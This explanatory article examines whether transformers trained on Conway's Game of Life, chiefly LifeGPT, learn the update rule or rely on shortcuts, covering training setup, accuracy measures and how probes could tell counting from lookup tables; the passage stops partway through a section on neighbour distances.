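# Transformers trained on Conway's Game of Life: do they learn the rule?

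## The Game of Life and the models trained to predict it

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of square cells that are each either live or dead and that all update at the same moment by one fixed rule. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in his *Scientific American* column of October 1970. The game has no players. Once someone chooses a starting board, the rule determines every later board.

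In the last few years, several research groups have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT and other large language models, to predict the next Life board from the current one, with each board written as a line of symbols. LifeGPT, by Berkovich and Buehler, is one such model. These models get almost every cell right. A model could do that by learning Life's rule or in some other way, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

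### The rule

A cell's eight neighbours are the cells that touch it along a side or at a corner. Gardner's *The Game of Life, Part I* gives the rule in three parts. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives. Any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. All cells update at once, so a newborn cell does not count as a live neighbour until the next step.

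The smallest pattern that repeats without standing still is the blinker, three live cells in a row. Here it is on a 5×5 board, with the number of live neighbours of every cell at step 0:

```
step 0       live neighbours   step 1       step 2
. . . . .    0 0 0 0 0         . . . . .    . . . . .
. . . . .    1 2 3 2 1         . . # . .    . . . . .
. # # # .    1 1 2 1 1         . . # . .    . # # # .
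. . . . .    1 2 3 2 1         . . # . .    . . . . .
. . . . .    0 0 0 0 0         . . . . .    . . . . .
```

The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell have three each, so they come to life, and the row becomes a column. The same counts apply to the column, so the second step turns it back into the row. The four dead cells diagonal to the middle cell also have two live neighbours each, but they stay dead, because a cell's next state depends on its current state as well as on the count.

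Gardner's board is an infinite plane, but a computer can only store a finite grid. The simplest approach is to treat every cell beyond the edge as dead. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* also describes joining the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom to form a torus, so that a pattern leaving on one side comes back on the other. Every cell on a torus has eight neighbours, so none needs special handling.

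### Neighbourhoods and situations

A cell and its eight neighbours form a 3×3 block called the cell's neighbourhood. Each of the nine cells has two possible states, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible neighbourhoods. In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, Gilpin (2019) treats Life as a function that maps each neighbourhood to one bit, the next state of the centre cell.

Most of the detail in those 512 blocks is irrelevant, because Life ignores where the live neighbours are and uses only how many there are. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, call the pair (*s*, *n*) a cell's situation, where *s* is its own state (0 or 1) and *n* its neighbour count (0 to 8). That makes 2 × 9 = 18 situations, and a rule of this kind is a table with 18 rows. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such tables. Life's looks like this:

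| Neighbour count | Arrangements of the neighbours | A dead cell becomes | A live cell becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | dead | dead |
| 1 | 8 | dead | dead |
| 2 | 28 | dead | **live** |
| 3 | 56 | **live** | **live** |
| 4 | 70 | dead | dead |
| 5 | 56 | dead | dead |
| 6 | 28 | dead | dead |
| 7 | 8 | dead | dead |
| 8 | 1 | dead | dead |

A cell is live at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it has exactly two and is already live. Otherwise, it is dead.

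An equivalent form of the rule adds up all nine cells of the neighbourhood, including the centre. A total of three gives a live cell, a total of four leaves the centre unchanged, and any other total gives a dead cell. A network that has learned the rule might compute either sum, so anyone searching its internals for a neighbour count should consider both. In either form, the rule is not monotone, as Ahmed and Davis (2026) stress in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, because adding live neighbours at first helps a cell live, but adding more kills it. A network therefore has to pick out an interval of counts, which a single threshold cannot do.

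The table also shows why a model can predict a high percentage of cells correctly without learning the rule. Of the 512 neighbourhoods, 56 + 56 + 28 = 140 lead to a live cell. On a random board with half its cells live, all 512 are equally likely, so about 27% of cells are live at the next step, and a model that always predicts "dead" is right about 73% of the time. On a random board with 80% of its cells live, crowding leaves nearly every cell dead at the next step, and the same model is right about 99% of the time.

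A 32×32 torus contains 1,024 neighbourhoods. One random half-full board will miss very roughly 70 of the 512 possible neighbourhoods, but ten such boards will almost certainly include them all. Gilpin therefore cautions that, for networks that apply one function to each neighbourhood, equal accuracy on training boards and new boards does not measure generalisation in the usual sense, because the training data already contained every possible input.

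### Why Life suits the question

*Emergent World Representations*, a study of a GPT-type model trained on moves from the board game Othello, examines whether such networks memorise surface statistics or rely on an internal representation of the process that generates their data. This is hard to answer for models trained on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the process that produced the text. In Life, that process is a rule that fits in the table above, and a few lines of code can check every cell of every prediction.

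Conway chose the rule after long experiment because he wanted small patterns with long and unpredictable histories. One of Gardner's examples is the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells. It takes 1,103 steps to settle into a repeating state and produces six gliders along the way, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the board. According to Wikipedia, Life is Turing complete on an infinite grid, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation a computer can. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether a given pattern will ever appear.

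Those last two results do not strictly apply to the boards in the transformer experiments, because a torus has finitely many possible boards and every history on it must eventually repeat. But a 32×32 torus has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible boards, and no training set or network could hold more than a vanishing fraction of them. A model that predicts correctly on arbitrary new boards of that size therefore cannot be looking up whole boards it has memorized.

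In *GPT Game of life*, the developer atroyn prompted an existing GPT model with 10×10 boards and did no training, so the experiment doesn't show what training on Life can teach a model.

### How a decoder-only transformer predicts a board

GPT-style models are decoder-only transformers, which take a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words. In a Life model they can be single cells, 0 for dead and 1 for live, plus a few symbols to mark where a board begins and ends. Row after row, the blinker's first board becomes

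`00000 00000 01110 00000 00000`

(the spaces are there for the reader's eye), and the correct continuation is the next board:

`00000 00100 00100 00100 00000`

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Every 1 gets the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the model also needs a position encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *Foundations of Large Language Models (2025)* describes the two parts of each layer, attention and a feed-forward network.

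Attention moves information between tokens. From the vector at each position *i* the layer computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, all of them vectors too. How well the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j* sets the weight that *i* gives to *j*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

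Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors and *z*ᵢ is the output at position *i*. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. *LLM Biases (2026)* likens attention to a fixed budget that each position divides among the tokens. A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

An average can be used to count when the number of items is fixed. Suppose a head gives a weight of 1/8 to each of the eight neighbours of the blinker's middle cell, and the value is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. Two of the neighbours are alive, so the average is 2/8, which is the neighbour count divided by eight. A transformer could count this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do.

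The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position without using information from other positions. If attention has already brought a cell's own state and its neighbour count into one vector, the feed-forward network could compute the cell's next state from them.

The sums in the formula stop at *j* = *i* because of the causal mask, which gives every later token a weight of zero. Without the mask, training would be pointless, because the symbol the model has to predict would already be in its input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* adds the practical reason that later tokens do not exist yet when the model generates text. The mask does little harm in Life, since the whole current board comes before the first cell of the next one. However, while the model predicts the next board, attention can also draw on the next-board cells already written, which are a possible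 distraction because the rule does not use them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next symbol. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to raise the probability of the symbol that actually follows. To produce a board, the model picks a symbol, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the board is complete. Neither training nor generation includes explicit instructions to treat the symbols as a grid or to count neighbours.

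Researchers can't tell what such a network has learned from its answers alone, so they also use probes and ablations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the neighbour count, from the model's internal activations. An ablation removes or replaces part of the model or of its training to show what depends on that part.

### Why a transformer is a harder test than a convolutional network

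A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same small block of weights at every cell of the board. A 3×3 block covers exactly one cell's neighbourhood. Gilpin showed that a single convolutional layer with 3×3 blocks, followed by layers that work on each cell alone, can represent any cellular automaton with a 3×3 neighbourhood. For Life, the first layer only has to extract the centre cell and the neighbour count.

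A network that can compute Life can still be hard to train. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the 25 weights of a minimal convolutional network by hand so that it computed Life perfectly, but only about 4.7% of their training runs on the same design found a solution. With three times as many filters, more than half of the runs succeeded. Ahmed and Davis have since traced much of the difficulty to the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. They kept the minimal design but replaced the usual function with a quadratic with trainable coefficients, and the network learned Life in all 128 runs. When they froze those coefficients, the success rate fell to 78%.

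These networks are given the neighbourhood, so they don't have to find it. Other systems that are given it also do well. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a circuit of logic gates that computes each cell from its 3×3 patch. The circuit learned Life perfectly with 336 active gates and then ran on a larger grid than the one used in training. In *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019), Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues showed that a plain look-up table could learn the single-cell rule without error from a few board transitions. Deep convolutional auto-encoders, which had to learn the function from whole board to whole board, did less well.

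The built-in neighbourhood also changes what we can conclude from perfect accuracy. On a torus, a network with one 3×3 layer followed by cell-by-cell layers cannot use distant cells or treat one corner of the board differently from another. If it predicts every board correctly, it must therefore have a local rule.

A transformer offers no such guarantee. It applies the same weights at every token, as MIT's *Transformers* notes convolutional networks also do. But attention can draw on any earlier token, however far away on the grid, and the position encoding lets the calculation vary by position. The model could in principle learn one procedure for the middle of the board and another for the edges.

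The transformer also has to learn from examples which tokens are neighbours on the grid. In the flattened 5×5 board, the blinker's middle cell is token 13, and its neighbours are tokens 7, 8, 9, 12, 14, 17, 18 and 19. On a torus 32 cells wide, the neighbour above is usually 32 tokens back, while the left-hand neighbour of the first cell in a row is the last cell of that row, 31 tokens ahead. Guo and Liu trained transformers and a standard convolutional network on Life on an 8×8 torus. The convolutional network simulated it without error, whereas the transformers' success depended on the position encoding. Some transformers were also perfect, so the architecture can simulate Life on this board. Guo and Liu conclude that the convolutional network's structure improves its reliability rather than its capability.

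## LifeGPT: training a transformer on flattened boards

In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained what they believe is the first transformer to predict the next state of a two-dimensional cellular automaton. They considered the convolutional networks used in earlier work "more than half way to the solution" before training starts, and wanted to know whether a model without that head start could learn Life from examples. They work in a materials laboratory at MIT and hope eventually to extract rules like Life's from growing tissue and other biological systems. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2024 and in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2025.

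### One training example

Each training example is a single string, made up of a short task statement, a start board and the board that follows it under Life's rule. For the blinker on its 5×5 board, the string would be:

```
@PredictNextState<0000000000011100000000000> [0000000100001000010000000]$
```

The at sign marks the start of the string and the dollar sign marks its end. The start board is in angle brackets and the next board is in square brackets. LifeGPT's real boards are 32×32 tori, so each one is 1,024 digits long, with nothing to mark where a row ends.

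The tokenizer turns each character into one token. The two boards take up 2,048 tokens and the rest of the string takes 23, which gives the sequence length of 2,071 listed in the preprint's settings. The tokenizer can produce 256 different tokens, but these strings use only 20.

To get a prediction, Berkovich and Buehler give the trained model the string up to the end of the start board, and the model writes the next board cell by cell. To write each cell, the model needs that cell's current state, which is always exactly 1,026 tokens before the last token in the sequence so far.

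### The model

LifeGPT is a decoder-only transformer with 12 layers. Each token's vector has 256 numbers, and each layer has eight attention heads, whose queries and keys have 64 numbers each. Assuming a feed-forward network of the usual size, the model has roughly 13 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Berkovich and Buehler built it with Phil Wang's open-source library *x-transformers* and trained it on a workstation graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

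LifeGPT uses rotary position encoding. Before a layer compares a query with a key, it rotates both by angles proportional to their positions in the sequence, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens. A head can therefore learn to attend a fixed number of tokens back, whichever cell the model is working on. According to Guo and Liu, LifeGPT uses a partial version, which rotates only some of the numbers in each query and key. Distance is measured along the flattened sequence, so the encoding does not represent rows and columns separately.

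### The training boards

The training set has 10,000 pairs of boards, each made up of a random start board and the correct next board, which a short program computed. Berkovich and Buehler chose 10,000 densities from 0 to 1 and made one start board for each, using the density as the probability that any given cell was live. The start boards therefore range from empty to full. An earlier training set of roughly half-full boards had left the model weak on sparse ones. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the whole set).

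The 10,000 pairs contain 10.24 million single-cell updates. Even the rarest of the 512 neighbourhoods, those with four or five live cells among the nine, should each appear about 8,000 times.

### Forgetful causal masking

During training, Berkovich and Buehler used the usual causal mask and also hid a random 15% of the earlier tokens, a technique called forgetful causal masking. Liu, Geng and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022). They suspected that language models rely too heavily on the most recent tokens, and that hiding earlier tokens at random would push a model to use distant ones too. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, the technique raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 55.7 to 59.2 when the prompt included no worked examples.

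During training, attention cannot use a hidden token in any layer, but the model still has to predict it. The first token is never hidden, so there is always something to attend to. After training, no tokens are hidden. Liu and colleagues varied the hidden share at random between 0 and 15% and found that this worked better than a fixed share, whereas Berkovich and Buehler describe hiding a predetermined percentage.

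The argument about distant tokens fits Life well, since the cells that determine the next board are far back in the sequence. But the technique also hides some of those cells. If 15% of cells are hidden, all nine cells of a neighbourhood are visible only 0.85⁹ ≈ 23% of the time. LifeGPT therefore made about three quarters of its training predictions for the next board with at least one relevant cell missing.

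The masking still seems to have helped. Berkovich and Buehler report that accuracy rose faster over the epochs with it. The model also reached 100% on their ten-board test set when its answers were sampled at random from its own probabilities, which no earlier version trained on the full range of densities had done. However, the masking used more memory, so they cut the batch, the number of boards processed at once, from 20 to 5. Smaller batches can mean more weight updates per epoch, which alone could speed up learning. The preprint doesn't report the effects of the two changes separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the masking.

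### Why the training loss stays high

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that is always certain and right has a loss of zero, and one that gives every cell a 50% chance of being alive has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per cell. LifeGPT's loss fell quickly to between 0.4 and 0.2 and stayed there. The model was predicting next boards almost perfectly, even though this loss seems high for a deterministic task.

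Berkovich and Buehler suspect that the start boards are to blame. The loss covers every token in the string, including the cells of the start board, and those are random, so earlier cells give almost no help in predicting later ones. A short calculation supports this explanation. On a random board of density *p*, the lowest average loss per cell that any model can achieve is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

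Averaged over all densities from 0 to 1, this comes to exactly ½. The start board makes up 1,024 of the 2,070 tokens that the model has to predict, so even a model that applied Life's rule perfectly would have a loss of about

$$\frac{1024 \times 0.5}{2070} \approx 0.25$$

which is inside the observed range. The forgetful masking should raise the figure a little further, because a cell's next state is often uncertain when part of its neighbourhood is hidden.

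This makes the loss nearly useless for judging whether the model has learned Life. If a model gave the correct state of every cell in the next board a probability of 99% instead of 100%, its loss would be only 0.005 higher, but a board sampled from those probabilities would contain about ten wrong cells. Berkovich and Buehler cite the flat loss curve as a reason to doubt that longer training would have removed the model's last errors. I find that unconvincing as stated, because removing those errors would hardly change the curve.

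### One-step accuracy

Every two epochs, Berkovich and Buehler tested the model on ten boards. Five were random boards with densities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the other five held known patterns such as the glider, the blinker and the R pentomino. They searched the training set for the test boards, excluding the empty and full ones, and found none.

They repeated each test at five sampling temperatures. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each symbol. At 0 it always picks the most probable one, and at 1 it draws at random according to its own probabilities. After about 20 epochs, cell accuracy was at least 99.9% at every temperature, meaning at most about ten of the 10,240 cells were wrong. Temperature 0 gave the best results at almost every stage. From epoch 16 on, the model usually got every cell right and otherwise missed one or two.

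The ten boards are a fairly easy test, though. The empty and full boards both lead to an empty board, and the pattern boards are mostly dead cells before and after the step. By a rough estimate, a model that always predicted "dead" would get more than 90% of the cells right.

Berkovich and Buehler got better evidence from a wider test, in which they ran the model at temperature 1 on 110 new random boards with densities from 0 to 1. It predicted 109 of the 110 next boards perfectly (99.1%). About a fifth of the boards were so crowded that nearly everything died, but many of the others required a mixture of births, survivals and deaths. The result is more impressive because the model's outputs were sampled at random. If the model had given the wrong symbol a probability of even 1 in 10,000 on average, about 11 of the 112,640 cells drawn should have been wrong.

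The one failure was on a board with a density of about 0.954, where the correct next board is almost certainly empty. Berkovich and Buehler attribute it to the temperature, which is plausible because sampling a single cell wrongly makes the whole board wrong.

Guo and Liu report much lower scores for a model they label LifeGPT, but these do not contradict the results above. They retrained a smaller model, with four layers and about a million parameters, and tested it on a harder task in which it had to work out unfamiliar rules.

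### What "topology-agnostic" means

The preprint's full title calls LifeGPT "topology-agnostic". A grid's topology determines which cells are neighbours, including at the edges. Berkovich and Buehler use the term to mean that they built no information about the grid's size or its joined edges into the model, which had to learn both from the training pairs. *AutomataGPT* (Berkovich, David and Buehler, 2026), a follow-up that covers many rules, also describes LifeGPT as having had no prior knowledge of the grid's topology.

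Berkovich and Buehler trained and tested LifeGPT only on 32×32 toroidal boards, so the term does not mean that the trained model can handle any grid. They also fixed its output at the number of tokens such a board needs, so the accuracy figures don't show whether it would have stopped in the right place by itself.

No model could handle several topologies with this prompt, because the prompt doesn't specify the topology. The same 1,024 digits could describe a 32×32 torus, a 16×64 torus or a 32×32 board with dead cells beyond its edges, and these usually have different next boards. A model trained on one can't be expected to give the right answer for the others. The preprint's abstract describes a need for algorithms that generalise across grid configurations and boundary conditions, but LifeGPT's experiments do not test such generalisation. They show that the same general-purpose architecture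 can learn one particular topology from examples.

### Learned or approximated?

After the test on 110 boards, Berkovich and Buehler argue that LifeGPT "effectively learned the rules for Life". Later, having run the model for many steps and found a few wrong cells even at temperature 0, they write that it does not exactly replicate the Life algorithm but is "approximating it in an extremely effective, while occasionally fallible, manner".

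The second description is more accurate. At temperature 0 the model doesn't sample randomly, so on those boards it must have given the wrong symbol a higher probability than the right one. The function it computes therefore differs from Life's rule on some boards. But "approximating" could mean that the model applies one local rule everywhere and occasionally misreads a neighbour, or that it relies on shortcuts that almost always agree with the rule.

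Berkovich and Buehler suggest that the errors may come from an intrinsic limit on how well transformers can model deterministic systems. Guo and Liu trained transformers that simulated Life without error, which is evidence against such a general limit, although their 8×8 boards had only a sixteenth as many cells as LifeGPT's. In *AutomataGPT*, Berkovich and colleagues return to the stronger claim that LifeGPT learned to apply Life's update rules. They also suggest that a cellular automaton's rule could serve as an internal "world model", a simplified representation of the system that guides a network's predictions.

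The LifeGPT preprint cannot settle whether the model learned the rule, because all of its evidence concerns the model's outputs. It reports no probe of the model's activations, for neighbour counts or anything else, and no analysis of which cells the model's attention heads use.

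## What stored boards, shortcuts and a local rule would each predict

At least five methods could give a model scores as high as LifeGPT's. It could store whole boards and the boards that follow them. It could use shortcuts based on the board's density, such as predicting "dead" wherever live cells are crowded. It could hold a separate table of the 512 neighbourhoods for each position on the grid, or a single table that it uses at every position. Or it could count each cell's live neighbours and compare the count with thresholds. Only the shared table and the neighbour count are local rules, because only they apply one function from neighbourhood to next state at every cell.

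The table below lists what each method predicts. Shifting a board means sliding it across the torus, so cells that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge. The correct next board shifts by the same amount.

| Method | New boards | New densities | Shifted boards | New grid sizes | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored boards | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Distant cells affect each prediction |
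| Density shortcuts | Most cells right, few boards perfect | Accuracy rises or falls with density | No change | No change if density is the same | Estimates of crowding; exact neighbours matter little |
| One table per position | Correct if training filled the tables | Correct if training filled the tables | Correct if training filled the tables | Fails at new positions | Different calculations at different positions |
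| One shared table | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct if the model can still find the neighbours | Separate signals for different arrangements of the same count |
| Neighbour count and thresholds | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct if the model can still find the neighbours | One signal for all arrangements of the same count |

### Stored boards

There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ possible 32×32 boards, but the LifeGPT preprint gives the number as 2³², about 4.3 billion, which is the number of possible single rows. From that figure, Berkovich and Buehler calculate that their 10,000 training boards were less than 0.0003% of all boards. The true fraction is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁵, which makes the preprint's case against stored boards far stronger. In *AutomataGPT*, Berkovich and colleagues correctly count 2²⁵⁶ boards for a 16×16 grid.

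Stored boards wouldn't help much as approximations either. Two random half-full boards differ in about 512 cells, and the closest of 10,000 stored boards would differ from a new one in roughly 450. A model that copied the closest board's successor would get about 60% of cells right, which is worse than predicting that every cell is dead.

Success on new boards therefore rules out stored boards as the main explanation. But Gilpin's caution applies here, because new boards add no new local cases. A set of 10,000 half-full boards already contains each of the 512 neighbourhoods about 20,000 times.

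Lucas and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of training data. One step on a 30×30 grid gives one example to a model that predicts the whole board at once, but 900 to a model that predicts single cells. Their whole-board auto-encoder still had low accuracy at that size after 100,000 steps of training data. They suggest that training may have pushed it towards memorising the transitions instead of learning the local rule.

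### Density shortcuts and the always-dead baseline

The crudest shortcut is to predict "dead" for every cell. Its score depends only on how many cells are live at the next step. On a random board of density *p*, that share is

$$L(p) = 56\,p^3(1-p)^5 + 28\,p^3(1-p)^6$$

The first term covers cells with exactly three live neighbours, whatever their own state. The second covers live cells with exactly two.

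At a density of 0.2, about 21% of cells are live at the next step, so the always-dead model scores 79%, compared with 73% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.8. Its lowest score on a torus is 63%, at a density of about 0.37. LifeGPT's training set covers densities from 0 to 1. Averaged over that range, 1/9 + 1/30 = 13/90 of cells are live at the next step, so the always-dead model scores about 86%.

Some of the convolutional networks that Springer and Kenyon trained ended up predicting "dead" for every cell, whatever the input. They also trained their minimal network on boards of one fixed density at a time. It succeeded most often at a density of 0.35, in 14% of runs, close to the density where the always-dead model does worst. They suspect that such boards help because they contain many of the cases that produce live cells.

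Knowing a board's density alone does not improve on this baseline. The share of live cells on the next board never exceeds about 37%, so "dead" is the best guess for every cell at every density. A better shortcut has to use some local information, and it can then get very close to the rule without matching it. For example, a model might handle 17 of the 18 situations correctly but predict that a dead cell with no live neighbours comes to life. On half-full boards, only one cell in 512 is in that situation, so the model predicts 99.8% of cells correctly. At a density of 0.05, 63% of cells are in that situation, and its accuracy falls to 37%.

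This is why tests at new densities are informative. In *The Geometry of Logic*, Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained tiny transformers to add and subtract numbers up to 100. The variant that did best on such numbers had a median error of 1.8 on them, but nearly 12,000 on numbers from 2,000 to 5,000.

### Cell accuracy and board accuracy

Cell accuracy can also look better than it is because a board has so many cells. If a model gets each cell right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 32×32 board right with probability *a*¹⁰²⁴. For a cell accuracy of 99.9%, that is

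$$0.999^{1024} \approx 0.36$$

so only about 36% of boards have no wrong cell. Board accuracy would be about 90% at a cell accuracy of 99.99%, and 99% at 99.999%.

However, the errors may not be independent. A cell accuracy of 99.9% means about one wrong cell per board on average. Board accuracy would be zero if every board had one wrong cell, but 99.9% if all the errors fell on a few completely wrong boards.

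Errors clustered in Guo and Liu's retrained LifeGPT. The model simulated unfamiliar rules for eight steps on an 8×8 torus, predicting 512 cells per rollout. It predicted 99.8% of cells correctly and completed 64% of rollouts without an error. If the errors had been independent, only 36% of rollouts would have been perfect. We should expect some clustering in rollouts, because one wrong cell can cause others at later steps.

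High board accuracy is therefore much better evidence than high cell accuracy that a model handles every common situation correctly. It still doesn't show that the model uses the same function everywhere.

### One table per position or one for the whole board

A model with a separate table for each position would need 1,024 × 512 = 524,288 entries. LifeGPT has roughly 13 million parameters, so its size alone doesn't rule out such tables.

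The training data also doesn't rule out a model that learns the same rule separately at every position. With 10,000 half-full boards, each neighbourhood appears about 20 times at each position, and there is about a 0.2% chance that at least one of the 524,288 combinations of position and neighbourhood is missing. LifeGPT's final training set, where neighbourhoods with four or five live cells are rarer, is probably missing about 90 combinations, too few to cause many errors on new boards. Such a model could therefore pass almost any test on random boards, including shifted ones.

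To tell from a model's behaviour whether it uses separate tables for different positions, researchers would need to train it on boards where some neighbourhoods appear in only one part of the grid. If they then shifted those boards, a model with a shared table would still predict correctly, but a model with separate tables would fail wherever it had no entry. Errors concentrated at particular positions also suggest that a model doesn't treat all cells alike. In one of Guo and Liu's transformers, 95% of the errors fell on the border cells, which make up 44% of the board.

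Other failures are evidence against both kinds of table. An earlier version of LifeGPT, trained only on roughly half-full boards, did badly on sparse boards, although its training data covered every neighbourhood at every position. A model that applied correct tables would do equally well at every density, so this version must have been doing something else, at least on sparse boards.

Failure on a new grid size is harder to interpret. The neighbour above a cell is usually 32 tokens back on a board 32 cells wide, but 16 tokens back on a board 16 cells wide. A transformer could have learned a perfect shared table and still fail on the smaller board because it used the wrong cells as neighbours. The test requires both finding the neighbours and applying the rule, and only applying the rule should carry over unchanged.

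### A table of 512 neighbourhoods or a count

A correct table of all 512 neighbourhoods and a correct neighbour count give the same next state for every neighbourhood, so they agree on every board, at every density and over any number of steps. Lucas and colleagues used this equivalence. They could run their learned model, whether a decision tree or a neural network, on all 512 neighbourhoods and replace it with a table of the outputs without changing the results.

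The two methods do differ in how much they can learn from incomplete data. The 5×5 blinker board contains only 16 of the 512 neighbourhoods and 6 of the 18 situations. Berkovich and colleagues point out that a single step from a board containing *N* situations is compatible with 2¹⁸⁻ᴺ count-based rules. For the blinker, that is 2¹² = 4,096 rules. Without the assumption that only the count matters, 2⁴⁹⁶ tables fit the same step.

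Lucas and colleagues compared learners of both kinds. Their look-up table predicted "dead" for any neighbourhood it had not encountered, and it needed 20 steps of training data to become perfect. A decision tree needed fewer steps because it predicted the correct result for many neighbourhoods it had not encountered. Researchers could run a similar test on a transformer by removing some neighbourhoods from its training boards. LifeGPT's training set contained all 512 neighbourhoods, so testing it on new boards can't show which method it uses.

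A model's errors might show whether it uses a lookup table or applies thresholds to the number of live neighbours. One wrong table entry affects a single arrangement of live cells, while a misplaced threshold could affect all 70 arrangements of four live neighbours. But LifeGPT made too few errors to sort this way, and a perfect model makes none, so telling the two methods apart in such models requires examining their internal workings.

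The minimal network for which Springer and Kenyon chose the weights by hand shows what a count looks like from the inside. For a cell with state *s* and neighbour count *n*, the first layer computes two numbers, and the second combines them:

$$A = \max(0,\; n + s/10 - 3), \qquad B = \max(0,\; n + s - 2), \qquad \text{output} = \max(0,\; B - 10A)$$

An output of 1 means live and 0 means dead. The cases around the thresholds work out as follows:

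| Cell | Live neighbours | *A* | *B* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Live | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Live | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

The first layer gives all eight neighbours the same weight, so it discards their arrangement. Later parts of the network could not distinguish three live neighbours in a row from three scattered around the cell. A network that looked up each neighbourhood in a table would have to keep the arrangement until it had identified the neighbourhood.

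Ablating part of a table should cause errors on particular arrangements of neighbours, whereas ablating a counter should affect many arrangements with the same count. Researchers could also try to change the count directly. If the network counts live neighbours, raising its internal count from two to three should bring any dead cell to life, however its neighbours are arranged.

### When a network has a world model

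Even perfect predictions do not show that a network represents the system it predicts. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves. They think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, so they define a world model by what a network's internal activations contain.

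Their definition starts with a world *W* and a process α that turns it into input data. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into activations at some layer. These contain a world model if a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, can recover from them what another simple function φ computes directly from the world:

$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In Life, *W* is the board, α writes it out as tokens and φ could be the function that gives every cell's neighbour count.

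Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function can compute it from the input, and "emergent" only if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it helps determine what the network does.

These conditions exclude several obvious candidates in Life. The current board is already in the input, and the next board is the output. The neighbour count doesn't qualify as learned either if "simple" means linear, because it is the sum of eight input cells, and a linear probe could read it from the raw board.

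A better candidate is a set of 18 yes-or-no values that record which situation each cell is in. No weighted sum of the input cells can be 1 for exactly three live neighbours and 0 for every other count, since it would have to rise from two to three and fall again from three to four. The situations can't be worked out from the output either, since an empty board and a full board both lead to an empty board, although their cells are in different situations.

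The neighbour count can still be informative if the probe uses only the vector at one token. Before the first attention layer, that vector contains information about only one cell. If a probe can read the neighbour count from the same token's vector at a later layer, attention must have brought in information from the neighbours. Li and colleagues also suggest comparing a probe's success with its success on a random function of the input. For Life, an untrained copy of the transformer could serve as the comparison.

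The causal condition requires an intervention, such as raising the model's internal count of a dead cell's live neighbors from two to three. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if it fully determines the output. In Life, the function from situation to output would then be the 18-row rule table.

A network could meet all these conditions whether it counts live neighbours or uses a shared lookup table. If it had one unit for each possible neighbourhood, a linear probe could detect a dead cell with three live neighbours by adding up 56 units, one for each arrangement of those neighbours. Distinguishing the two methods requires testing whether the network responds the same way to different arrangements with the same count.

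A network is unlikely to satisfy the equations exactly, and Li and colleagues accept good approximations. They warn that an approximate match may mean that a world model explains only part of the network's behaviour. Researchers found this in the Othello model, which represents the board internally but also uses brittle heuristics. A Life transformer could likewise count neighbours on most boards and use a cruder method on the rest.

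## Finding a cell's neighbours in a flattened grid

A model has to find a cell's neighbours before it can count the live ones or look up the whole neighbourhood in a table. Life transformers read the board in raster order, row after row in a single sequence. This keeps left and right neighbours together but puts the cells above and below a whole row away. Berkovich and Buehler compare LifeGPT's flattened boards to the input of a vision transformer, which also turns an image into a sequence of tokens. However, a vision transformer's tokens are usually patches of many pixels, while each of LifeGPT's board tokens is a single cell.

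### Distances along LifeGPT's string

LifeGPT's two boards have 1,024 cells each, with three characters between them, so a cell's next state always comes 1,027 tokens after its current state. The left neighbour's current state is one token before the cell's own, which is 1,028 tokens before the cell's next state. The current state of the neighbour above is 32 tokens before the cell's own, or 1,059 before the next state.

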